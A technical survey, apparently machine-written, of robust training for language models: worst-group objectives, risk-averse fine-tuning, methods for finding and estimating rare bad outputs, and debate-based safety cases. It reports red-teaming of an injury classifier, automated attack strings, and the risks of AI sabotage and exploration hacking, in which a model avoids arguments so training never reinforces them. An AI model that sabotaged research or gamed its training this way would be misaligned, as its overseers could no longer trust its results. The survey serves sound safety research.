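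A single reward model cannot serve groups that disagree. Reward models usually assume that people prefer response A to response B with probability $\sigma(r_A-r_B)$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards. Suppose that 80% of raters prefer A nine times out of ten, and the other 20% prefer B nine times out of ten. Together they prefer A 74% of the time, so a single reward model would score A 1.05 higher than B. Separate models would score A 2.20 higher for the majority and 2.20 lower for the minority. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters would make the 1.05 estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to either group's value.

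If developers tune a language model strongly on the single reward, it will almost always answer A. If each user scores 1 for getting the response their group prefers and 0 otherwise, the majority then scores 1 and the minority 0. A max-min objective makes the model give each answer half the time, because any other split leaves one group below 0.5. Both groups then score 0.5, and the average over all users falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

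Telling the model which group a user belongs to would remove this conflict, since everyone could get the response they prefer. That is reasonable for matters of taste, but on questions of fact it would mean giving people whatever answer their group prefers.

### The cost to everyone else

A pure worst-group objective accepts any loss to the other groups in return for the smallest gain to the worst one, as long as none of them becomes the new worst group. It is also indifferent between two models with the same worst-group loss, even if one of them is much better for everyone else. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the objective can be too conservative and propose a compromise:

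$$\min_\theta\ \Big\{(1-\chi)\sum_g\mu_g L_g(\theta)+\chi\max_g L_g(\theta)\Big\}$$

The weights $\mu_g$ are fixed and add up to one, and could be equal or match each group's share of users. Setting χ to 0 gives a weighted average, and setting it to 1 gives the worst-group objective. If $q_g$ is the adversary's weight on group *g*, the group's total weight is $(1-\chi)\mu_g+\chi q_g$, so every group keeps at least $(1-\chi)\mu_g$ however well the model does on it.

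Suppose a developer must choose between two models, and 90% of the users belong to a majority group and 10% to a minority. The first model has a loss of 0.2 on the majority and 1.0 on the minority, and the second has losses of 0.7 and 0.8. The second model has the lower worst-group loss, but its average loss is 0.71, compared with 0.28 for the first. With $\mu_g$ set to the groups' shares, the combined objective selects the second model only if χ is above about 0.68.

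The formula makes the trade-off explicit but does not determine χ, and Ramesh and colleagues leave its tuning to future work. The right value depends on what the losses represent. Giving most users slightly less helpful answers may be acceptable if it prevents serious harm to a few, but not if it only yields a negligible improvement on prompts that no model can handle well.

The objection is also weaker when improving the model on one group does not make it worse on another. DoReMi improved the large model on every source, so nobody had to weigh one source against another.

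### Grouping prompts by the model's success rate

In reinforcement learning, prompts can differ greatly in difficulty, and their difficulty changes as the model improves. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, therefore form groups from the model's current success rate, which requires no labels. Their method, Prompt-GDRO, modifies GRPO as follows:

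1. For each prompt, record whether at least one of eight sampled answers was correct, and average this over recent visits to the prompt.
2. Sort the prompts into ten groups by this average. Move a prompt to another group only when its average has clearly crossed a boundary, so that prompts don't keep switching because of chance.
3. Keep a running average of each group's training loss per prompt. Using the loss per prompt prevents a group from gaining weight merely because it is large.
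4. Give each group a weight that grows exponentially with this average, up to a maximum of 15.
5. Multiply the GRPO advantages by the weight of the prompt's group. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward for the prompt, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards.

Despite its name, the method often gave the highest weights in the experiments to prompts of intermediate difficulty, rather than to those the model failed most often. GRPO advantages for a single prompt add up to zero, so the training loss in step 3 is a poor measure of how often the model fails. If every rollout for a prompt fails, all its advantages are zero, and multiplying them by 15 has no effect.

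The link to the worst-group objective is also loose in theory. Panaganti and colleagues showed that exponential weights correspond to a smoothed maximum, which can exceed the true maximum by up to $\ln(B)/\eta$ for *B* groups and sharpness η. With ten groups and their setting of η = 0.65, this bound is 3.5. For comparison, they trained with four rollouts per prompt, which limits any advantage to about 1.7.

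They trained three sizes of Qwen3, an open language model, on about 14,100 mathematics prompts. The table gives pass@8, the percentage of benchmark questions for which at least one of eight sampled answers was correct.

| Model | Ordinary GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.7 | 55.7 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.3 | 63.7 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.0 | 67.6 | 5.6 |

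Panaganti and colleagues report these as relative gains of 9.7%, 13.1% and 9.0%. They used the best checkpoint from each run, so the scores may be somewhat higher than those of the final models. Average accuracy per answer also improved. On the MATH 500 benchmark, it rose from 50.6% to 63.2% for the smallest model and from 73.5% to 76.2% for the largest.

These are good results for mathematical ability, but they do not guarantee performance on the worst group. Pass@8 is a best-case measure because it counts a problem as solved if any of eight answers is correct. A developer worried about bad answers would want to know how often all eight were acceptable.

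Panaganti and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy in a small separate test on mathematics problems. Models trained with ordinary GRPO solved 33.9% of the problems in the worst group on the first attempt, compared with 37.7% for a simpler form of group DRO and 39.6% for Prompt-GDRO. The simpler form concentrated its weight on about 12 groups, while Prompt-GDRO spread its weight over about 24.

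A second method in the same paper does not change the weights but gives some groups more rollouts than others, keeping the average number fixed. Its pass@8 scores were 56.1%, 62.3% and 67.8%, close to those of Prompt-GDRO. This suggests that much of Prompt-GDRO's benefit could come from spending less effort on problems the model already solves.

### When the worst source keeps changing

Training data often come from several named sources, such as mathematics, code and general conversation, and the source with the highest loss can change during training. Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026) counted these changes in *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*. The worst source changed on average 41 times per 1,000 steps in fine-tuning on examples, 31 in preference training and 20 in reinforcement learning. Rates in individual experiments ranged from 0 to 124. They smoothed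 the losses and rewards before counting, but some changes may still be noise, particularly when two sources are almost equally hard.

Fixed proportions cannot follow such changes. An adaptive method can, but measuring the loss on every source at every step would be expensive. Zang and colleagues' method, DUCB-OGD, uses only the losses on the batches it trains on anyway. At each step it selects the source *k* with the highest value of

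$$\hat\mu_k+2C\sqrt{\frac{2a\ln H}{N_k}}$$

The first term, $\hat\mu_k$, is an average of the losses observed on that source, weighted toward recent ones. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, where $N_k$ counts how many times the sampler has chosen the source, also weighted toward recent choices, *C* is an upper limit on the loss, and *a* controls how much the sampler explores. *H* is the length of the sampler's memory in steps. The name combines this rule, a discounted upper confidence bound, with online gradient descent, which updates the model.

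With three sources and 1,000 steps, the theory gives a memory of about 55 steps. If the sampler draws nothing from a source for that long, $N_k$ falls to about 37% of its earlier value and the bonus grows by 65%, so the sampler eventually returns to the source even if the source's last recorded loss was low. In practice, Zang and colleagues add randomness to the bonus so that each batch contains several sources, because large batches from a single source could make the model forget the others.

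They measure performance by dynamic regret. At each step, they compare the current model's loss on its worst source with the lowest worst-source loss that any model could achieve, and they add up the differences:

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\max_k L_k(\theta_t)-\min_\theta\max_k L_k(\theta)\Big]$$

For *K* sources and *T* steps, they proved that the expected regret grows no faster than $K^{1/4}T^{3/4}$, apart from logarithmic factors. The average regret per step shrinks as $(K/T)^{1/4}$, so halving it can take 16 times as many steps. They also proved that no method restricted to the same information can do much better in general. A method that repeatedly tests the current model on old examples reduces the average regret faster, but needs more computation as the old examples accumulate.

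The upper bound, like the theory of group DRO, assumes convex losses, so evidence that the method works on language models must come from experiments. The table compares DUCB-OGD with uniform sampling, which draws equally from all sources. It gives percent accuracy on the worst test category and the average over all categories.

| Training and model | Worst, uniform | Worst, DUCB-OGD | Average, uniform | Average, DUCB-OGD |
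|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B | 27.2 | 28.5 | 39.4 | 37.9 |
| Fine-tuning, Llama3.1-8B | 22.1 | 24.2 | 26.0 | 25.3 |
| Preferences, Qwen2.5-3B | 76.8 | 79.3 | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| Preferences, Llama3.2-3B | 73.8 | 77.4 | 81.1 | 81.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on puzzles, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.9 | 21.8 | 29.0 | 28.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on common sense, GLM4-9B | 77.9 | 84.9 | 84.1 | 87.7 |

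The worst result improved in all six settings. In both fine-tuning settings, however, the higher score fell by more than the lower one rose. These settings had only two tests, one of mathematics and one of following instructions, so the higher score can be calculated from the average and the lower score. The lower score rose by 2.2 percentage points for Llama3.1-8B and 1.4 for Qwen2.5-7B, while the higher score fell by 3.5 and 4.3 points, respectively. In preference training and on the common-sense questions, both the worst and the average accuracy improved.

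The evidence is strongest for preference training with Qwen2.5-3B, which Zang and colleagues repeated three times. The gain on the worst source was 2.6 points, with a standard deviation of 1.0. The largest gain in the table, from 77.9% to 84.9%, is less certain than it looks. These accuracies match 67 and 73 correct answers out of 86, so the difference may be only six questions.

Simpler methods, and methods that need more compute, sometimes did better than DUCB-OGD. In preference training with Llama3.2-3B, fixed weights chosen separately for that model reached 80.2% on the worst source, compared with 77.4% for DUCB-OGD, although the same approach did worse than uniform sampling with Qwen2.5-3B. On Qwen2.5-3B, a method that first trains a specialist model for each source reached 80.3%, compared with 79.3% for DUCB-OGD. DUCB-OGD doesn't need specialist models and took almost exactly as long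 per step as uniform sampling.

The specialist models serve as baselines, like the bigram model in topic CVaR. DUCB-OGD compares raw losses instead, so it could focus training on a source only because it is harder to predict.

### Whether fresh data solves the zero-loss problem

Group DRO can lose its effect once a model fits every training example. Training on each example only once should avoid this. A model's loss on an example it has not yet trained on is an unbiased estimate of its loss on new examples from the same group, so the group's average loss can be close to zero only if the model does well on that group. Text is also partly unpredictable, which keeps the average loss above zero.

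This conclusion is an inference from how the problem arises. None of the experiments described here compares a worst-group objective on fresh and repeated data with everything else held equal. Zang and colleagues deliberately avoided repeating data, and their results are consistent with it. But topic CVaR also helped on the mixture with 10% reviews, where the training settings imply about three passes through the data. Three passes may be too few for a model to memorize millions of sentences.

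Group DRO can fail even when the model does not fit its training data perfectly. DoReMi's largest proxy model did worse than ordinary training, although its average loss, about 2 per token, was too high for it to have memorized its data.

It is also hardest to avoid repeating data from the groups that most need protection. DoReMi raised the share of YouTube subtitles in the Pile from 0.4% to 5.0%. If a training run on the original proportions used every text once, a run of the same length on the new proportions would use the subtitles about 12 times. A developer can instead give the subtitles a larger weight in the loss, but then a few examples have a large influence on each step, which makes training noisier. Neither repeating nor reweighting the subtitles adds new information about the group.

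Reinforcement learning generates new rollouts at each step but often reuses the same prompts. Panaganti and colleagues trained for hundreds of steps with 256 prompts per step, so they went through all 14,100 prompts about every 55 steps. A model could become reliable on these prompts without becoming equally reliable on new ones of the same kind. The recorded success rates would then overstate its ability, and the prompts would move into easier groups too soon. This risk is also an inference, and developers could check for it by measuring each group's success rate on prompts held out of training.

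## Training against rare bad outputs, from 2022

The methods above give more weight to certain prompts or sources of text, which a developer can select in advance. If one question in 10,000 concerns a certain subject, the developer can write more such questions and make them a quarter of the training prompts. Rare outputs are harder to collect. If a model lies in one of 10,000 answers to the same prompt, the developer can't tell which answer will contain the lie until the model has produced it.

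### Why ordinary reinforcement learning rarely reaches them

For a prompt *x*, let $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the model's probability of output *y*, $r(y)$ the reward, and *b* a baseline such as the mean reward. Reinforcement learning changes the parameters in the direction

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big(r(y)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Each term contains the output's probability, so a rare output has little influence unless its reward is extreme. Developers estimate this sum from rollouts, and an output the model never samples contributes nothing to the estimate. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out that the probability of an unsampled output can fall only indirectly. Training may raise the probability of other outputs, which leaves less for this one,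 or may penalize similar outputs, and that effect may generalize to this one.

Suppose each training step uses 4,096 rollouts. A bad output with a rate of 1 in 10,000 appears 0.41 times per step on average, and about two-thirds of steps contain no example of it. At a rate of 1 in a million, it appears about once in 244 steps, so a run of 1,000 steps would include about four examples.

A larger weight on bad outputs doesn't make them appear more often. For a one-in-a-million output to count as much as all other outputs together, its weight would have to be about a million. Most training steps wouldn't include the output at all. When it did appear in a batch of 4,096 rollouts, it would count 244 times as much as the other 4,095 combined, so the update would depend almost entirely on the details of a single answer. The updates would be right on average but have very high variance.

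Ordinary reinforcement learning would slow down as bad outputs became rarer, even with unlimited samples. Suppose a single parameter, the log-odds of a bad output, determines its probability *p*, and the reward is 0 for a bad output and 1 otherwise. With a step size of 1, each step lowers *p* by about *p*². Going from 1% to 0.1% takes about 900 steps, and going from 0.1% to 0.01% takes about 9,000. A real network could do better by generalizing from more common failures, but the objective doesn't guarantee that it will.

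### People and tools searching for failures

People can write examples of bad outputs instead of waiting for a model to produce them. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), the AI safety organization Redwood Research tested this with adversarial training, which means searching for examples that a model gets wrong and training on them. The system read three sentences of a story and had to add another without introducing a physical injury to any character. A language model proposed continuations, and a classifier with 304 million parameters filtered out those it scored as introducing an injury. A continuation that introduced an injury but passed the filter counted as a catastrophic failure.

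The first classifier trained on 166,210 labeled examples from fan fiction. Three rounds of attack followed, with retraining after each:

1. Contractors wrote examples by hand and checked them against the classifier's score, which gave 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased the handwritten examples, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that still passed the filter. This gave another 12,514.
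3. Contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most effect on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. This gave 4,904 more.

The researchers set a very strict threshold, rejecting any continuation that scored above about 0.2%, which excluded more than half of the proposals. Raters still found the filtered stories about as good as unfiltered ones, so a threshold this strict was practical for this task.

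Ziegler and colleagues collected 100,033 new examples to measure the failure rate on ordinary text, and 2,447 of them contained injuries. The original and final classifiers each missed two of these, so most of the reliability came from the strict threshold. With so few misses, the test could not have detected even a halving of the failure rate.

Adversarial training made deliberate attacks slower. The average time to find a failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The final classifier also resisted most of the examples that had fooled earlier versions. But a contractor using the tool could still find a failure in about half an hour on average, which is a low barrier for a system that is supposed never to fail.

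Daniel Ziegler, the first author, gave a more critical assessment later that year in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, published under the name dmz (2022). The team had hoped for a system with no detectable failures and fell well short. Adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate on random samples, and blatant failures remained. A colleague using the tools took about 40 minutes to write a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of being injurious, low enough to pass.

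dmz suggested several reasons. The instructions rewarded contractors for getting the lowest possible score, so they wrote borderline cases, and the classifier had few blatant ones to learn from. The team updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the final tools, which let them repeat the same tricks. The classifier may also have learned to recognize the style of the attacks instead of the injuries. It had not even learned the attacks well: at an ordinary threshold of 50%, it labeled more than 99% of the held-out examples from the tool as harmless, although most were injurious.

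These flaws make the study weak evidence against adversarial training in general. dmz proposed testing adversarial training on failures that take skill to produce, so that a model needs no special ability to avoid them. An injury classifier can fail because it misreads a sentence, and a larger model might fix that without any progress on reliability.

### Penalizing the worst responses

Another approach uses the model's own rollouts but trains only on the worst ones. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, applied CVaR, the average over the worst fraction α of cases, to the rewards of a language model's responses. For a batch of *B* responses with rewards $R_i$, let *q* be the reward that separates the worst fraction α from the rest. A standard estimate of the direction that improves CVaR is

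$$\frac{1}{\alpha B}\sum_{i:\,R_i\le q}(R_i-q)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

The factor $R_i-q$ is negative for every response below the threshold, so training lowers the probability of each one in proportion to how far below it falls.

Chaudhary and colleagues used a simpler version, which runs ordinary reinforcement learning on the lowest-scoring responses in each batch. Training starts with the whole batch, so the model can learn what good responses look like, then gradually drops the higher-scoring responses until only the lowest-scoring fraction α remains. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model helps keep the text coherent.

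They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write positive continuations of movie reviews and non-toxic continuations of offensive text. The table gives the average score on the worst prompts, with standard deviations over three runs in parentheses. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Risk-averse version |
|---|---|---|
| Positive movie reviews | −1.16 (0.37) | −0.44 (0.51) |
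| Non-toxic online comments | 1.69 (0.03) | 2.06 (0.06) |
| Non-toxic continuations of web text | 2.56 (0.08) | 2.83 (0.05) |

The improvements on the two toxicity tasks are large compared with the variation between runs. The result for movie reviews is less certain, and the risk-averse model was also slightly worse at predicting ordinary positive reviews.

However, these scores measure performance on difficult prompts, not how often a given prompt produces a rare bad response. The method also selects the worst responses across a batch of prompts, so difficult prompts can make up most of the selection.

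CVaR also increases the influence of rare outputs only modestly. At α = 20%, which is within the range that Chaudhary and colleagues tested, an output that occurs once in 10,000 responses makes up about 1 in 2,000 of the selected responses. α would have to be 0.02% for that output to make up half of them, and a batch of 4,096 would then contain less than one selected response on average.

### One model for several levels of risk

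The risk-averse version needs a separate training run for every value of α. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained one model that takes α as an input, so a developer can choose the degree of caution after training. Their objective is

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(G(x,Y;\alpha)\big)\Big]$$

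where *Y* is a response sampled at risk level α, and *G* is its reward minus a penalty for differing from the starting model. This objective takes CVaR over responses to the same prompt before averaging over prompts, so a difficult prompt cannot use up the whole tail.

The method uses the dual form of CVaR instead of sorting the responses. A second network, trained together with the language model, predicts the threshold for each prompt and risk level α. To make the language model respond to α, Liu and colleagues added five sets of adjustments to its attention layers, the parts that combine information from different positions in the text. A small network mixes the five sets according to α. This increased the number of parameters by about 1%.

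They trained a model with 70 million parameters on five risk levels from 0.1 to 0.9 and tested it on levels in between. The table compares it with models trained with Chaudhary and colleagues' method. Each score is the average over the worst fraction α of responses, and higher is better.

| Model | Harmlessness, α = 0.2 | Harmlessness, α = 0.8 | Positive reviews, α = 0.2 | Positive reviews, α = 0.8 |
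|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Fixed at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Separate model for each α | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| One risk-conditioned model | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The single model nearly matched separate models trained for each risk level. On harmlessness, though, the most cautious fixed model did almost as well at both levels, so being able to choose α added little. Choosing α seems more useful for movie reviews, where the most cautious fixed model scored only 0.79 at α = 0.8, but the standard deviations there were about 0.2.

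The strictest level used in training was the worst tenth of responses. An output that occurs once in 10,000 responses would still make up only 0.1% of that tenth. Liu and colleagues also leave open how to choose α for a particular use. They warn that someone could deliberately choose a less cautious setting, and recommend that developers limit the range of settings in areas such as medicine.

### Training a second model to find bad outputs

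CVaR can only select from the outputs that the model happens to produce. Zhao and colleagues therefore train a second language model, the proposal, to produce low-reward outputs on purpose. Their method, RePULSe, then lowers the probability of those outputs in the main model. For each prompt, a training step works as follows:

1. Sample outputs from the main model and use them for ordinary reinforcement learning.
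2. Sample other outputs from the proposal and score them with the same reward model.
3. Weight these outputs by how likely they are under the main model and how low their rewards are, and lower their probability in the main model accordingly.
4. Train the proposal to produce likely, low-reward outputs more often.

The proposal should produce outputs that are bad but that the main model might really give. Outputs that the main model would almost never give are less useful. Zhao and colleagues express this as a target distribution,

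$$\sigma_\theta(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,e^{-\beta r(y)}$$

where β controls how strongly the target favors low rewards. Suppose good outputs have a reward of 5, bad ones a reward of −5, and β is 1. The target then multiplies the odds of a bad output by *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000. An output with a rate of 1 in 10,000 under the main model would make up about 69% of the target.

Sampling from the target exactly is impractical, so the method samples from the proposal and corrects the difference with importance weights. Each sample's weight is its target probability divided by its probability under the proposal, and the method rescales the weights to sum to one. The correction works only if the proposal produces bad outputs. Samples from the main model would rarely include any to reweight. The proposal's training loss also penalizes it for missing parts of the target, so that it doesn't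 keep repeating one kind of failure.

The main model's update has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(y)-b)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]\;-\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\sigma_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first part is ordinary reinforcement learning, which maintains the average reward. The second part, weighted by λ, lowers the probability of outputs from the target distribution. Setting λ to zero leaves only ordinary reinforcement learning.

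The one-parameter example shows why the second part can help. If nearly all outputs from the target are bad, each step lowers *p* by a roughly constant percentage instead of by *p*². Going from 0.1% to 0.01% then takes no more steps than going from 1% to 0.1%. That percentage falls only when *p* becomes so small that bad outputs no longer dominate the target.

### What RePULSe achieved

The first experiment was small enough to calculate the probability of a bad output exactly. DistilGPT2, a small language model, completed the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward, and an output was bad if it contained a word from a fixed list, mostly swear words. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the probability of a bad output quickly at first and then hardly at all. RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level, with almost the same average reward.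 This result agrees with the calculation for one parameter, though a list of swear words is a much easier target than most harmful behavior.

Zhao and colleagues then trained two chat models, one with 135 million parameters and answers of up to 20 tokens, and one with a billion parameters and answers of up to 100 tokens. The 20,000 training prompts mixed ordinary requests with attempts to provoke harmful answers. The researchers inspected sample outputs to choose a reward threshold below which most answers were extremely bad. On new prompts, RePULSe gave better combinations of average performance and bad-output rate than the other methods, though with the smaller model this advantage appeared only at low rates of bad outputs.

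The evaluation drew 50,000 answers from each trained version of the smaller model and 10,000 from each version of the larger one. These samples are too small to show whether RePULSe makes a one-in-a-million failure rarer.

The researchers also searched automatically for token strings that would provoke bad answers when added to a prompt. An attack succeeded if at least one of 1,000 sampled answers fell below the reward threshold. RePULSe appeared to reduce the success rate, but this test used only ten prompts.

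The second set of samples roughly doubles the computation per step. Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same total number of samples, so RePULSe updated the main model half as many times. RePULSe still did better, but they had used a strong penalty for differing from the starting model, which made training converge sooner. With weaker penalties, two passes through the prompts with RePULSe could beat two passes with the other methods but did much worse than four passes with those methods. Training the main model for longer can therefore be a better use of limited computation.

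RePULSe also depends entirely on the reward model. If the reward model gives a bad answer a high score, the proposal is not trained to find it, and ordinary reinforcement learning makes it more likely. The experiments could not reveal this problem because they used the same reward model to train the system and to identify bad answers in the evaluation.

The method may also miss extremely rare failures. The proposal learns from the outputs it samples, so if it starts as a copy of a model that almost never fails, it may have no failures to learn from. Zhao and colleagues expect finding failures to be harder with well-trained models and leave better search methods to future work. A proposal that succeeded at scale would be a model trained to produce harmful outputs, which could be dangerous if someone stole or leaked it.

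### Estimating rates too low to sample

After training, a developer would want to know how rare the bad outputs have become. With ordinary sampling, the developer would need about three million answers without a failure to show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in a million. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested whether other methods could estimate such rates with far fewer samples.

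Wu and Hilton used small language models with one, two or four layers, and estimated how often a random input would make a particular token the model's most likely next token. The true rates ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these events even once. To measure the true rates, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. A one-in-a-billion token would appear only about four times in that many inputs, so the measured rates for the rarest tokens are uncertain by about half.

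Two of their methods use importance sampling, the same correction that RePULSe uses. They search for inputs that lead to the rare token, sample those inputs more often, and reduce their weights to match. If *D* is the original distribution of inputs and *S* the one used for sampling,

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[\text{rare output}]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim S}\left[\frac{D(x)}{S(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{rare output on }x\}\right]$$

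An input that appears 1,000 times as often as usual therefore counts only a thousandth as much.

Another method, quadratic logit decomposition, doesn't require finding a failure. It records the model's internal activations on *n* ordinary inputs and splits each set of activations into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part to make *n*² artificial examples, and counts how many would produce the rare token. The resulting estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent, which Wu and Hilton assume.

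All these methods were better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the most accurate. But its estimates were sometimes exactly zero, because the search had found no input that led to the token. The scoring formula doesn't work with zeros, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which a developer wouldn't have.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison without that adjustment. Importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens, and quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate their rates. Their method splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with artificial activations, keeps those closest to producing the rare token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. If half the activations pass at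 each of 20 stages, the estimated rate is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

This method had less bias, but its errors varied more from token to token. When the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, it did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When the score penalized underestimates much more, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it usually overestimates. A developer checking for catastrophic failures might prefer overestimates, even though they cause more false alarms.

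The models in these experiments always chose the most likely token, so the experiments concern rare inputs. Angell and colleagues estimated how often random sampling produces a harmful answer to a fixed prompt, using a version of importance sampling that Parulekar and Liu describe. They changed a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then reweighted the answers to match the original model. Like RePULSe, this method relies on a second source of bad outputs, but it measures their rate without reducing it.

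Wu and Hilton also suggest training a model to lower its estimated rate of bad outputs. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, because the estimate comes from failures that the search has found. Methods based on activations could in principle reduce the risk of failures that no search can find. Wu and Hilton did not train a model this way, and they studied only single-token outputs, which a developer could block. Lies and harmful plans take many tokens and are much harder to define precisely.

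### Forecasting from a smaller set of prompts

Jones and colleagues instead forecast how the worst prompt's risk grows as a model receives more prompts. They fit a line to the ten highest failure probabilities among the evaluation prompts, after transforming them in a way that extreme value theory suggests, and extend it to larger numbers of prompts. If $p_n$ is the highest probability expected among *n* prompts, the line corresponds to

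$$-\log p_n\approx C\,n^{-k}$$

with constants *C* and *k* estimated from the evaluation.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁶. The tenfold increase in prompts has shrunk the size of the exponent from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. At the same rate, three more tenfold increases would reduce it to 6 × 0.75³, or about 2.5. The worst of a million prompts would then fail about once in 340 answers, although no prompt in the evaluation had a failure probability above one in a million.

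Such forecasts are sensitive to small errors in the evaluation. Changing the probability for 100 prompts from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ would lower the forecast for a million prompts to about one in 6,000, and changing it to 10⁻⁹ would raise the forecast to about one in 60. Fitting ten results is more stable than using two, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts still depend on which prompts are in the evaluation. The forecasts also assume that the same pattern continues beyond the measured prompts. They could miss a failure with a specific trigger if none of those prompts resembles the trigger.

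## Average and worst-case honesty guarantees in debate, from 2021

Christiano argued in *Low Stakes Alignment* that good average behavior is enough when each decision has low stakes. He calls the other half of AI alignment "handling catastrophes". It concerns what later authors call high-stakes settings, where one bad decision can do harm that no later training can undo.

His low-stakes goal is a limit on the total loss compared with an aligned system. Let *u* be the largest difference in value that any single decision can make, *k* the delay before developers can retrain the system on a decision's results, counted in decisions, and *T* the total number of decisions. (Christiano writes ρ for *u*, but debate researchers use ρ for something else.) Apart from a constant factor, the loss should grow no faster than

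$$u\,k\,\sqrt{T}$$

With *u* = 1 and *k* = 10, this is 1,000 after 10,000 decisions and 10,000 after a million, so the average loss per decision falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Christiano warns that even when each decision has low stakes, things could still go badly wrong in thousands of small steps, each too hard for people to understand.

The argument also assumes that developers can score each decision correctly, which they can't do if the work is too complex for them to check. Debate is one proposal for getting better scores.

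### Debate as a training game

In debate, one model answers a question, a second argues that the answer is wrong, and a judge decides who wins. The judge is a person or a model that imitates one. Reinforcement learning then rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in 2018.

The judge can settle a debate without understanding the whole answer. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a model that submits a large change to a program. A second model objects that one function returns a wrong value. The dispute narrows step by step until the remaining question is which version of a library the program uses, and the judge only has to look that up.

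Theoretical guarantees for debate usually describe an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither debater can raise its expected reward by changing only its own strategy. Real training stops short of that point, so researchers also study approximate equilibria, in which neither debater could gain more than a small amount δ by switching. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one debater commits to a strategy first, and the other gives its best response. Developers can approximate this by updating the responding model several times for each update of the first.

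### A safety case for low-stakes use

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written at the UK government's AI Security Institute, sets out what a developer would have to show to rely on debate training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Here the system is an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. It works in an offline data center for about 12 hours and sends back a research paper, after which the company resets the data center. The main danger is sabotage, such as faked results.

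The argument rests on four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game, and not just a point where small changes no longer help.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a fraction $e_0$ of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, *e*.
4. A system with error rate *e* cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

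Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, whatever the model believes. The other debate results described here also concern correct answers.

The error fraction adds a second term to Christiano's limit on the total loss:

$$u\,k\,\sqrt{T}+u\,e_0\,T$$

The new term grows in proportion to the number of decisions, so the average loss per decision no longer approaches zero. With *u* = 1, *k* = 10 and $e_0$ = 1%, the two terms are equal after a million decisions, at 10,000 each. After 100 million decisions, the original term is 100,000 and the new one is a million. More experience can't remove the new term, because it comes from errors that the debate doesn't penalize.

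For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much harm as possible and compare the number of bad actions that sabotage would require with the number expected in one run. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 1%, and sabotage takes 30 bad actions. The expected number is 10. But the *e*/*p* limit applies to runs as well as to groups of prompts, so an average of 1% over 100 runs could come from one run made up entirely of bad actions. The developer would also need evidence that errors do not cluster. Retraining during a run helps, but only after the delay *k*.

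The first claim has the largest gap. A model might avoid trying certain arguments so that training never reinforces them, a behavior called exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues have several ideas for ruling it out but no established method, and they do not think current techniques can support a strong safety case of this kind.

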